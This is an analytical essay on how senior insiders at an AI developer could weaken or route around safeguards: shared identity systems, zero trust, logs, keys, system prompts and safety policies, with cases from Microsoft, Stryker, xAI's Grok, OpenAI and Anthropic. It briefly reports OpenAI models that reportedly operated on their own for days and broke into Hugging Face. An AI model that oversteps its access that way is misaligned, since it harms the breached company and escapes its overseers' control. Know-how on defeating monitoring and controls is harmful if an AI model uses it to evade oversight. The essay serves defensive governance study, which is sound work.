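Insiders can use control of one layer to gain control of others. The manufacturer's administrator and Sharp both did this, and a chief executive can do it through appointments and budgets. Of the findings, this one applies best to executives, and the warning signs apply less well. Most saboteurs had lost a job or a dispute, and 80% had already attracted attention for troubling behavior at work. An executive planning to misuse a powerful AI model may be doing very well, and employees may hesitate to report an arrogant chief executive for behavior that would get a technician disciplined.

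Closing accounts promptly when people leave would have prevented many of these attacks, but it does nothing about a leader who is still in office. Someone with the authority to lock a person out also has to order it. Opexus's managers had that authority over both brothers and failed to use it on one, but an administrator at an AI company doesn't have it over the chief executive.

Executives can also order staff to do what an administrator must do alone. Sharp changed the log retention policy secretly because he had no legitimate reason to change it. A chief executive could request the same change to save storage costs, and the log administrator would make it openly. Even a log that no administrator can rewrite would then record only an authorized change.

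But an executive who works through other people has to let them know something. In the sabotage study, somebody else knew about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, most often a coworker. When a chief executive gives an order, at least one other person knows about it, though perhaps not its purpose. That person may refuse, as Childs refused his managers. His case is a poor model, though, because he answered to nobody when he decided who deserved the passwords, and an administrator with that much control could obstruct an honest chief executive as easily as a dishonest one.

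## Can one identity system undo every layer at once?

When Opexus had to cut off two brothers' access, it missed one of them. Mistakes like this are a good reason to run every login through one identity system, where disabling one account ends a person's access everywhere. But whoever controls that system can also grant access to everything behind it.

### How single sign-on works

Single sign-on lets an employee log in once and then use many services. Suppose a researcher at the fictional AI developer wants to open the console that displays the company's logs.

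1. The console keeps no passwords, so it sends the researcher's browser to the identity system.
2. The researcher enters a password and usually confirms the login with a phone or a hardware key.
3. The identity system writes a token, a short digital message that names the user, the user's groups, the service the token is for, and the time it expires.
4. The identity system signs the token with a signing key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
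5. The console checks the signature using a matching public key. If the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired, the researcher gets whatever rights those groups have.

When the researcher opens another service, the identity system issues a new token without asking for the password again. The services can verify the token's signature, but not how carefully the identity system checked the researcher's identity.

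Anyone who has the signing key can write a token for any user. An administrator of the identity system doesn't need the key, because they can add an account to a group and the system will sign a genuine token that includes the new membership. The identity system has no record of issuing a forged token, but the only trace of the administrator's token is a record of an authorized change.

### Five layers behind one login

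At a company that uses single sign-on for everything, all five layers depend on the identity system:

| Layer | What it needs from the identity system | What an identity administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A list of who may use an unrestricted model | Add someone to the list |
| Access controls | The identity and groups of every user | Grant any permission |
| Logs | A list of who may change the log settings | Take over the log administrator's role |
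| Audits | The right name on each log entry | Act under a colleague's name |
| Hardware keys | The identity of the people who approve a release | Approve in their place |

The last row depends on how the company uses its keys. Many companies store encryption keys in a key-management service, which decrypts data for any person or program with permission. This is convenient when thousands of machines have to load the same model, but the service relies on the identity system to determine who has permission. If employees approve a release of the weights through an online tool, the tool also identifies them only by their tokens, so one administrator of the identity system could supply every signature that multi-party approval requires. Hardware keys that hold the decryption secret are harder to get around than ones that only confirm a login.

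Even if each of the five layers has its own supplier and team, their shared identity system is a common cause of failure under the beta-factor model.

Sharing a login system still has advantages. Some employers in the CERT sabotage study had failed to disable an insider's access, and a company with five separate login systems has five chances to make that mistake. One well-staffed system is probably also better defended than five neglected ones. A company that adopts single sign-on accepts a small risk of losing everything in exchange for fewer ordinary lapses. This tradeoff usually makes sense for protecting against thieves and departing staff, but not against the people who run the identity system.

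### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers used forged tokens to read the email of the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and many others. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, the hackers were linked to the Chinese state and got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They didn't need anyone's password because they could forge the tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

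The stolen key shouldn't have worked on government email. Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organizations, each with its own keys, and the stolen key belonged to the consumer system. But customers had asked for a single published list of the keys for both systems. When Microsoft provided one, it didn't adequately update the software that applications used to tell the two kinds of key apart, and Exchange Online, its hosted email service, accepted either kind. The stolen key could therefore open almost any Exchange Online account.

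Microsoft had also neglected the consumer system. It had automated key replacement for organizations but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing them after a manual replacement was linked to a major outage, and it had no alert to tell staff the age of active keys. It had planned to retire the stolen key in March of that year.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that monitored a log of mailbox access. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the day after they first noticed something odd. The log was available only to customers who paid for a premium service, so many organizations couldn't run the same check. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs as standard at no extra charge.

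Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from code-breaking with a quantum computer to an insider stealing the key during its creation, and was still investigating them nine months later. The intrusion shows how useful a copy of the key would be to an employee able to make one, though it isn't evidence that an insider stole it. An AI developer that rents its identity system from another company has to count the employees who handle that company's keys among its own insiders.

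### A flaw that could have opened almost every customer

Robert Joyce (2024), who had served on the review, credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to improve its basic security after the intrusion, in particular the company-wide Secure Future Initiative. But Practical 365 pointed out that an even more serious flaw went undetected throughout that program.

In 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for organizations. Each customer has its own section, called a tenant, and the most powerful account in a tenant is the global administrator. Mollema could have used the flaw to gain a global administrator's powers in almost any tenant in the world. He explains in *One Token to rule them all* that an attacker could have created new identities, granted them any permission, and extended that access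 to Microsoft's office software and cloud computing services. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and rates its technical impact as "total".

Mollema told Microsoft the day he found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it within days. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* says nobody appears to have exploited it. This is less reassuring than usual, because SecurityWeek reports that an intruder could have used the flaw without leaving any trace.

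A customer with three careful teams separately managing its logs, permissions and keys could still have been exposed, because a global administrator has authority over all three teams' accounts. Buying the log and key software from different suppliers wouldn't have helped either if employees logged in to both through Entra ID.

### The wiping of Stryker's computers

Someone who controls one administrative system can also erase many of a company's devices. Most large companies use endpoint-management software, which lets the IT department configure, update and erase laptops and phones from one console. On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted the Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, and wiped tens of thousands of its computers.

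Several first-hand accounts together support this description. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert about the attack a week later, with contributions from Stryker and Microsoft. It urged companies to guard against similar misuse of legitimate endpoint-management software, including by requiring a second administrator to approve device wipes. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm a global disruption of its Microsoft environment and say that staff had to regain access to it. Healthcare Dive reported that Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors the attack wiped 40,000 laptops.

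Other details are less certain. An unnamed source put the number of wiped devices at almost 80,000, while the attackers claimed more than 200,000, according to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*. Lobo's figure leaves out phones and servers, which may explain some of the gap. Security researchers at Cisco Talos thought the attackers had probably used the wipe function built into Intune, Microsoft's management console, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. Stryker first said it had found no malware, but later reported a malicious file that had helped the attackers hide their activity. The US Justice Department, which linked the group that claimed responsibility to Iran's intelligence ministry, described the incident as a "destructive malware attack" on a medical technology company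 it didn't name. The console was evidently important, but it may not have been the attackers' only tool.

Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing didn't fully recover until the first week of April, and hospitals had to reschedule some operations that needed custom implants. Some people who said they worked there wrote online that the attack had also wiped their personal phones, including the apps they needed to confirm a login, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker*. If so, the attack wiped both the computers and the apps many employees needed to get back into their accounts.

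Stryker's products that ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working, and Stryker said this was because they were independent of its corporate systems. But one of them, a messaging service called Vocera Ease, used Entra ID for its logins. Stryker said the attack hadn't affected this component. A service can have its own servers and network and still depend on the same login system as everything else.

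The attackers in the Microsoft and Stryker cases had to steal powers that some employees use every day. Insiders have misused such powers too. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports a 32-month prison sentence for an engineer who in 2023 locked his fellow administrators out of their company's network and demanded $750,000.

### Does zero trust constrain the person who writes the policy?

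Many security teams would recommend zero trust against these attacks. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the standard description of the design, compares an older kind of network to an airport, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint mix freely in the boarding area. An intruder who gets past such a network's outer defenses can often move around inside it. Zero trust checks access as close as possible to each file or service, and logging in to one doesn't automatically give access to another.

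Three components handle each request. The policy engine decides whether to allow it. The policy administrator, which is software and not a person, carries out the decision by creating any needed credential and opening or closing the connection. The enforcement point sits between the user and the resource and lets the request through or blocks it.

Suppose a researcher asks to open a file of model weights late at night. The policy engine can check the researcher's role and recent behavior, the laptop's security updates, the location and the hour. If these satisfy the company's policy, the engine approves the request and logs its decision. The policy administrator then sets up the session, and the enforcement point opens the connection. The engine can reevaluate the request during the session, for example if the researcher starts to copy far more data than usual.

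This improves protection against most insiders. An engineer who maintains test servers can no longer reach the weights just by being on the company network, and a stolen password is less useful on an unrecognized laptop.

It protects much less against the person who controls the policy engine. Suppose the fictional developer's identity administrator adds a rule that lets one account read the weights. Each time that account makes a request, the engine checks the user, the device and the hour, finds nothing wrong, and allows it. Checking more often doesn't help, because every check applies the same bad rule. The administrator could instead change the facts that the engine relies on, such as the account's role.

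According to SecurityWeek's account of the NIST guidance, subversion of the policy engine would be especially damaging and could come from an attacker with the right credentials or from a legitimate user's mistake. NIST also warns that administrators who can edit the engine's rules may make unapproved changes. It calls for properly configuring and monitoring the engine and the policy administrator, logging all changes to their configuration, and making those changes subject to audit.

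Such a log is useful if someone outside the identity team reads it and can have a change reversed. But in a thorough zero trust design, the log is also a resource behind the policy engine, so the person who writes the policy may also decide who can read the log. This fits poorly with NIST's own rule that different people should manage access control and audit. The warning about unapproved changes also doesn't cover a chief executive, who can approve the change.

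The Entra flaw exposed a different limit, which is that even a perfect policy can't stop requests that are never checked against it. The flaw involved tokens that Microsoft's services used among themselves. The Stack reports that these tokens weren't subject to conditional access, the Microsoft feature that checks requests against a customer's policies. NIST accepts that companies may not be able to implement every zero trust principle in its purest form.

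Companies that want to adopt zero trust can consult NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which offers voluntary advice and describes example systems developed with 24 collaborators. Zero trust reduces the number of people with broad access, which makes the remaining ones easier to watch. However, the people who write the policy are among them, and zero trust does not reduce their power.

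### What would limit an identity administrator?

Time-limited privileges are the easiest remedy to adopt. Administrators normally work with ordinary accounts and request full privileges for an hour or two when a task needs them. If five administrators have full privileges all week, there are 5 × 168 = 840 account-hours in which a stolen account is immediately useful to a thief. If each administrator has them for only four hours a week, the total falls to 20, about 98% less.

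That figure doesn't apply to a dishonest administrator, who can wait until the task is ready and then ask for the privileges. The request does leave a record with a time and a stated reason, and a company can require a colleague to approve it. Approval causes delays, which are most serious during an outage at night, when the approver may be asleep. Approvers may also stop reading the requests if administrators make dozens a week.

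Every company also needs a way back in if the identity system fails or someone misconfigures the policy. San Francisco had none when Childs refused to give up his passwords. The usual solution is an emergency account, which has very wide powers and is exempt from some of the normal checks so that it still works when those checks fail. A dishonest administrator would want such an account too, so companies lock its credentials away and set an alarm to go off whenever anyone uses it.

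The alarm protects against an administrator only if it reaches someone that administrator can't silence, such as an audit committee member or an outside security firm. It should also work without the main identity system, since the company will need the account most when that system is down. An emergency account costs little, but even a well-guarded one is a permanent exception to the company's rules. Staff also have to test it regularly, and each test gets them used to harmless alarms.

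Separate identity systems for logs and keys would do more, because they remove the common cause. The log store and the key-management service would have their own accounts, signing keys and administrators, and would reject tokens from the main system. At best, the fictional company's identity administrator would then control two layers (refusals and access) instead of five. If 2% of harmful attempts come from the insider, as the earlier calculation assumed, this would reduce the chance of joint failure from 2% to 0.003%.

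The real gain would be smaller, because a separate log store still records whatever name the main identity system supplies. An administrator who acts through a colleague's account can therefore mislead an auditor without touching the logs. Separation also puts no new obstacle in front of a chief executive who appoints both sets of administrators.

Separation is also expensive. The company needs two teams with enough people to cover holidays and resignations, and it has to remove each departing employee from both systems. Employees will dislike the extra login and ask for the systems to be connected. Microsoft's experience suggests that both problems are serious. Its separate consumer system fell behind on maintenance, and a shared list of keys then undid the separation. For most businesses, a second identity system would probably cost more than it was worth. The expense looks justified for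 the logs and keys that protect a very powerful model, provided the company budgets for the second system's upkeep and regularly tests that each system rejects the other's tokens.

The most ambitious remedy is to build services that no operator can log in to. Operators can only give a short list of commands, such as restarting a machine or installing an approved version of the software. Amazon describes the servers behind much of its cloud this way, and Apple makes a similar claim about Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its devices. An identity administrator who takes over an operator's account at such a service gains only those commands, and nobody can use maintenance as a cover for reading the data.

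People still write and approve the software, though, and anyone who can get a new version installed could add the missing login or send the data elsewhere. Control therefore passes from the operators to the people who approve releases. This is still an advantage, because reviewers can check a change before it takes effect and keep an exact copy of what they approved. But if the release tool recognizes those reviewers through the main identity system, that system's administrator may be able to approve the new version in their place.

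Operators of such a service also can't inspect a failing machine directly. They have to anticipate which measurements they will need, build tools to collect them, and accept that some outages will last longer. An AI developer could reasonably accept these limits on the machines that serve a finished model to customers, where the work is repetitive. It would be much harder to do so on the machines where researchers train and modify models, because experiments change daily and often fail in ways that nobody predicted.

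## Can AI safeguards be weakened by people entitled to change them?

The people who approve an AI developer's software releases can weaken a safeguard without forging credentials. Developers constantly adjust their models and rules, often to make the models safer or to stop them from refusing harmless requests. Some of these adjustments remove protection but appear in the records as routine work.

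### What can someone change without breaking in?

The fastest safeguard to change is usually the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. Staff can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Many companies also use classifiers, separate models that score requests or answers for danger and block those above a threshold.

Few companies publish who controls each of these settings, so the table describes a typical arrangement:

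| What changes | Who usually decides | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Product or model-behavior staff | Often, if many people's answers change |
| Model spec | A policy team and senior managers | Yes, if the company publishes it |
| Classifier thresholds | Safety engineers and product managers | Seldom, unless they run the same tests repeatedly |
| Exemptions for trusted users | Safety, sales or legal staff | Rarely, because everyone else's service stays the same |
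| Access to unrestricted models | Research and security managers | Almost never |
| Log retention | Security and legal staff | Almost never |
| Safety policy | Senior executives, sometimes with the board | Yes, if the company publishes it |

Each change that weakens a safeguard can have a good reason. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. Doctors complain that it blocks their questions about poisons, so managers raise the threshold to 70. The doctors get their answers, but some dangerous requests also get through, and the logs show no malfunction because the classifier is working as configured.

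Forethought describes a similar choice in a fictional AI project. Some engineers want to add ethical limits to a system that already follows any legal instruction, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. Without those limits, the system will later carry out legal but unethical orders, possibly including ones that help the project's leaders seize power. The managers need not be planning to seize power when they argue against the limits.

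A senior insider would probably benefit most from the least visible changes. An AI company's customers would be unable to see that one employee had access to an unrestricted model, just as FTX's customers couldn't see that Alameda was exempt from rules that applied to them.

### Three changes to Grok in 2025

Some of the best-documented changes to an AI product's instructions happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions publicly on his social network, X, so thousands of people can see when its behavior changes.

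In February 2025, X users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed it. He said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk wasn't involved. Code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek.

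xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Babuschkin didn't announce a stricter review, but argued that the system was working as it should because users could read the prompts. That openness was incomplete, since the prompt also told Grok not to display it. The Decoder (2025) reports that Babuschkin called this a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into answers about baseball and cartoons. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the behavior that day. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, made early in the morning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports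 that the person who made the change had circumvented xAI's review process.

This time xAI went further, promising to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. But it named nobody, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that it also didn't explain how an unauthorized person had gained such extensive access or why the change had at first gone unnoticed.

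The July case began around the 4 July weekend, when xAI updated Grok's published prompt. PolitiFact and Fortune (2025) report that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused its replies that evening.

In its apology, xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI held a piece of code responsible rather than a person. It removed the code, reworked the system and said it would publish the new prompt. By xAI's account, the old instructions entered through a separate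 part of the software, so someone who read only the published prompt on 7 July may not have known they were active.

According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* analysis, xAI instructed Grok on 11 July to act more independently, and on 15 July restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff".

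The public record made some of this easier to follow. xAI had explained that Grok, when asked for its opinion, was searching for what the company or Musk had said on the subject. Willison (2025) read xAI's GitHub entry for a mid-July change and identified the most relevant new line, which told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis.

Outsiders noticed all three failures because the changes affected public answers to many people. They had much less evidence when the prompt stayed the same. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or used some other control. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

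It also matters who gets to call a change unauthorized. xAI could call the May change unauthorized because the company's leaders disowned it. If a leader had ordered the same instruction through the proper review, the change would have been authorized, but users would have received the same answers.

### Grok's image tools

The next major change to Grok came in December 2025, when its tools for generating and editing images became available to everyone on X. Nobody at xAI described this change as the work of a rogue employee. Users began making sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

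xAI had relaxed its rules months earlier, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. xAI had originally advised the people who label its training data to skip sexual material, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that advice had changed. For most of the year, only two or three people worked on the AI safety team, and safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images.

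An unnamed source told CNN that, at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk had been "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. Gold reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that three members of the safety team announced their departures around the same time. If these accounts are right, leaders weakened several layers through hiring, instructions to staff and product decisions, all within their authority.

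The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, however, said in a statement to the Associated Press that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections. Musk said in January 2026 that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok.

Outsiders who saw the images could not see the decisions behind them. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal expert, told PBS that she had no visibility into Grok's internal safety systems. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims that the company dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders.

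In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's complaint cites published prompts telling Grok to "assume good intent" and saying that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. New Mexico followed on 1 December. The state wants $5,000 for each willful violation, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). The claims are unproven, but no executive can rewrite the statutes they rest on. The states sued almost a year after the images appeared.

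### When the safety policy itself changes

A developer's safety policy determines which safeguards a new model needs, so changing the policy can remove a safeguard before anyone builds it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both openly loosened commitments in such policies and given reasons. These changes are better evidence of who has the power to make them than of bad intent.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how dangerous a model's abilities must be before the company requires stronger protection. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, the adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires the company to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

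OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. The argument is coherent, but it means that a company under competitive pressure judges whether that pressure justifies weaker safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee can overrule it.

The same update stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI describes the purpose of the update as sharpening its focus on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for reducing them.

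Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a pledge to pause. Since 2023, the policy had contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

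Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that dangerous capabilities had proved harder to identify than expected and that one company couldn't meet the strictest security requirements alone. In exchange, version 3.0 added regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and outside review, which Anthropic (2026) presented as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

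In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, according to its change log. That freedom is a weaker safeguard than the old pledge because a cautious chief executive might use it, but a reckless one doesn't have to.

The old pledge had bound Anthropic only until its leaders decided to change it. The 2025 policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board's approval was a real second approval, harder to obtain than a chief executive's signature, but no regulator or customer could veto a change.

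A company can also loosen a policy by interpreting it. In early 2026, outside experts claimed that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model hadn't shown. Fortune (2026) revisited the dispute in July, after OpenAI models that had reportedly operated independently for days broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Whichever side was right, OpenAI was interpreting its own rule, and a log of policy changes would not have recorded that interpretation.

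People can also use the power to change a policy to strengthen it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 in response to the Hugging Face breach and to signs that its next model might reach the critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and this monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. These improvements would have come later if nobody could change the policy.

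### Do security standards cover a developer's own leaders?

The best-known scale for AI security comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
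| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Reaching SL4 or SL5 doesn't show that a company is safe from its own chief executive, even though insiders appear at the third level. The scale ranks attackers mainly by resources such as skill, staff and budget, and an executive who can order a change needs very little of any of them. RAND was also mainly concerned with theft of the weights, but an executive can misuse an unrestricted model inside the company without stealing anything.

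The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since tried to make the highest level practical by drafting recommendations on networks, buildings, supply chains and personnel. Such measures should reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. They would constrain a chief executive only if someone else decided who was cleared for access and could refuse the chief executive.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the third of its AI safety levels, dealt with insiders more explicitly. Its security requirements aimed to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, but version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, put "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard's scope. The term covered people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request more access. A chief executive and many engineers would seem to fit that description.

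Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. The exclusion may have been honest, since few companies could stop such people and claiming otherwise in the standard would mislead readers. But Anthropic still narrowed a security requirement shortly before having to meet it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved the safety levels to an appendix and put a roadmap in their place. The roadmap includes a plan to keep central records of important development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. The plan would cover more people than the old standard did. How well it protects against misconduct by leaders depends on who receives the findings.

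OpenAI's April 2025 framework recommends layered security and tight limits on access, but it doesn't name the company's leaders as a possible threat. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework, which it says explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The EU code requires signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, but gives them considerable freedom to decide how senior those insiders are.

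The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability, with stricter levels for models that could automate AI research. The recommendations therefore share the scale's focus on outside attackers and theft.

California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement does not cover authorized changes, which are the ones a senior insider is best placed to make.

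The clearest exception is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, its version of a model spec, published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This rule treats Anthropic's own leaders as potential adversaries. However, Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so the refusal lasts only as long as the people in charge of both want to keep it.

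### Can developers slow bad changes without delaying repairs?

Change control is the set of rules for proposing, approving and recording changes to a system. Adding public logs, waiting periods and a second approver to these rules could make it harder for a senior insider to misuse authorized changes, but each makes repairs slower or more expensive.

Public logs require the fewest resources. xAI publishes its prompts, and Anthropic lists each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Those revisions have become more frequent. Anthropic revised the policy three times between September 2023 and version 3.0 in February 2026, then reached version 3.4 by 8 July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Frequent revision may mean that staff are fixing problems, but it gives outsiders more to read, and a significant change is easier to miss among many small ones.

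Outsiders can also keep their own copies, which companies can't edit. ConductAtlas (2026), a little-known site that tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded in August 2026 that OpenAI had reorganized its safety standards page and replaced the April 2025 framework among the featured documents.

A log covers only what a developer agrees to put in it. Publishing every classifier threshold and trusted-user exemption would help attackers and expose customers, so the developer could reasonably give those details to an outside auditor instead. The developer could also publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, which would at least show when the model had changed.

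Waiting periods give people time to object. California's law lets a large developer make a material change to its safety framework and publish the new text and a justification up to 30 days later, so it imposes no waiting period. Requiring notice 30 days before the change would be much stronger against a leader who plans to weaken a safeguard, because employees, directors and regulators could respond while the old safeguard was still in place.

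A waiting period would do serious harm when a repair is urgent. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours. If xAI had been required to wait a week before disabling it, Grok could have kept producing antisemitic posts for more than eleven times as long.

One compromise is to let staff tighten safeguards immediately but make them wait before loosening any, though it isn't always clear whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard. Keeping logs for less time weakens an audit but protects users' privacy. Raising a classifier's threshold lets more dangerous requests through but may also stop it from blocking urgent medical questions.

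Companies could also allow immediate rollbacks, on the theory that the previous version has already passed review. This would have worked in February and May 2025, when xAI fixed Grok by restoring the old prompt. But in July, the fault came from old instructions being put back into use. An executive who could restore any earlier version could also pick the weakest. A safer rule would allow an immediate return only to the latest version that an independent reviewer still considered acceptable.

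For other emergencies, a change could take effect at once and expire after, say, three days unless a second person confirmed it. An engineer could then fix a dangerous fault at midnight without waiting for approval. A dishonest executive could use the same route, but would have at most three days before someone else had to agree. That's long enough to misuse an unrestricted model or copy the weights, so the emergency route should let people turn off access to either, but not grant it.

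NIST's catalogue of security controls already includes dual authorization, which requires two people to approve changes to chosen parts of a system. Such review can fail, as it did at xAI when reviewers missed the February change and an employee got around the review in May. If a chief executive wants the change, the larger problem is who appoints the second approver and whether employees would refuse an order they thought wrong. For the few changes that matter most, a director or outside body that the executive can't dismiss would be a better second approver.

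A company may have to rewrite a system prompt within the hour, but it can almost always wait a month before it shortens log retention, gives another person access to an unrestricted model or withdraws a public commitment. Requiring long delays and outside approval would therefore cause the least disruption for the changes that outsiders have the most difficulty seeing, and for changes to the policies that govern all the others. The developer's leaders would still have to adopt these requirements, and unless someone outside the company could enforce them, a later leader could repeal them through an authorized change.

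## Does separation of duties work when staff are loyal to the leader?

A second approver can stop a harmful change only if they are willing to refuse it. Separation of duties also assumes that the approvers will decide independently. An organization chart shows who has to approve an order, but not whether they would all approve it for the same reason, such as loyalty to the leader.

### What links people's decisions?

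Suppose the chief executive of the fictional AI developer wants private access to an unrestricted model and needs approval from five employees, all of whom the chief executive appointed and can dismiss. Even without a threat, a leader who hires people with similar views will tend to get similar answers from them.

Their pay can also give them a shared reason to comply. AI startups often pay staff largely in equity, which loses value for everyone if a refusal delays a product or drives investors away. Staff who think their company must build advanced AI before a less careful rival does may also all accept that as a reason to skip a check. Unlike the colluding fraudsters in ACFE's figures, these five employees could all comply without discussing the order.

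Some people defer to authority. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants reached the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 reached it. The participants had no careers at stake, so the percentages may not apply to a company, but the results suggest that refusal, like obedience, can spread.

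Approvers may also rely on each other. If the security lead signs because the legal team has signed, and the legal team assumed that security would look at the details, nobody has checked the order. A company can easily reduce this reliance by hiding each person's answer until everyone has given one, though colleagues who discuss the order among themselves will still know each other's answers.

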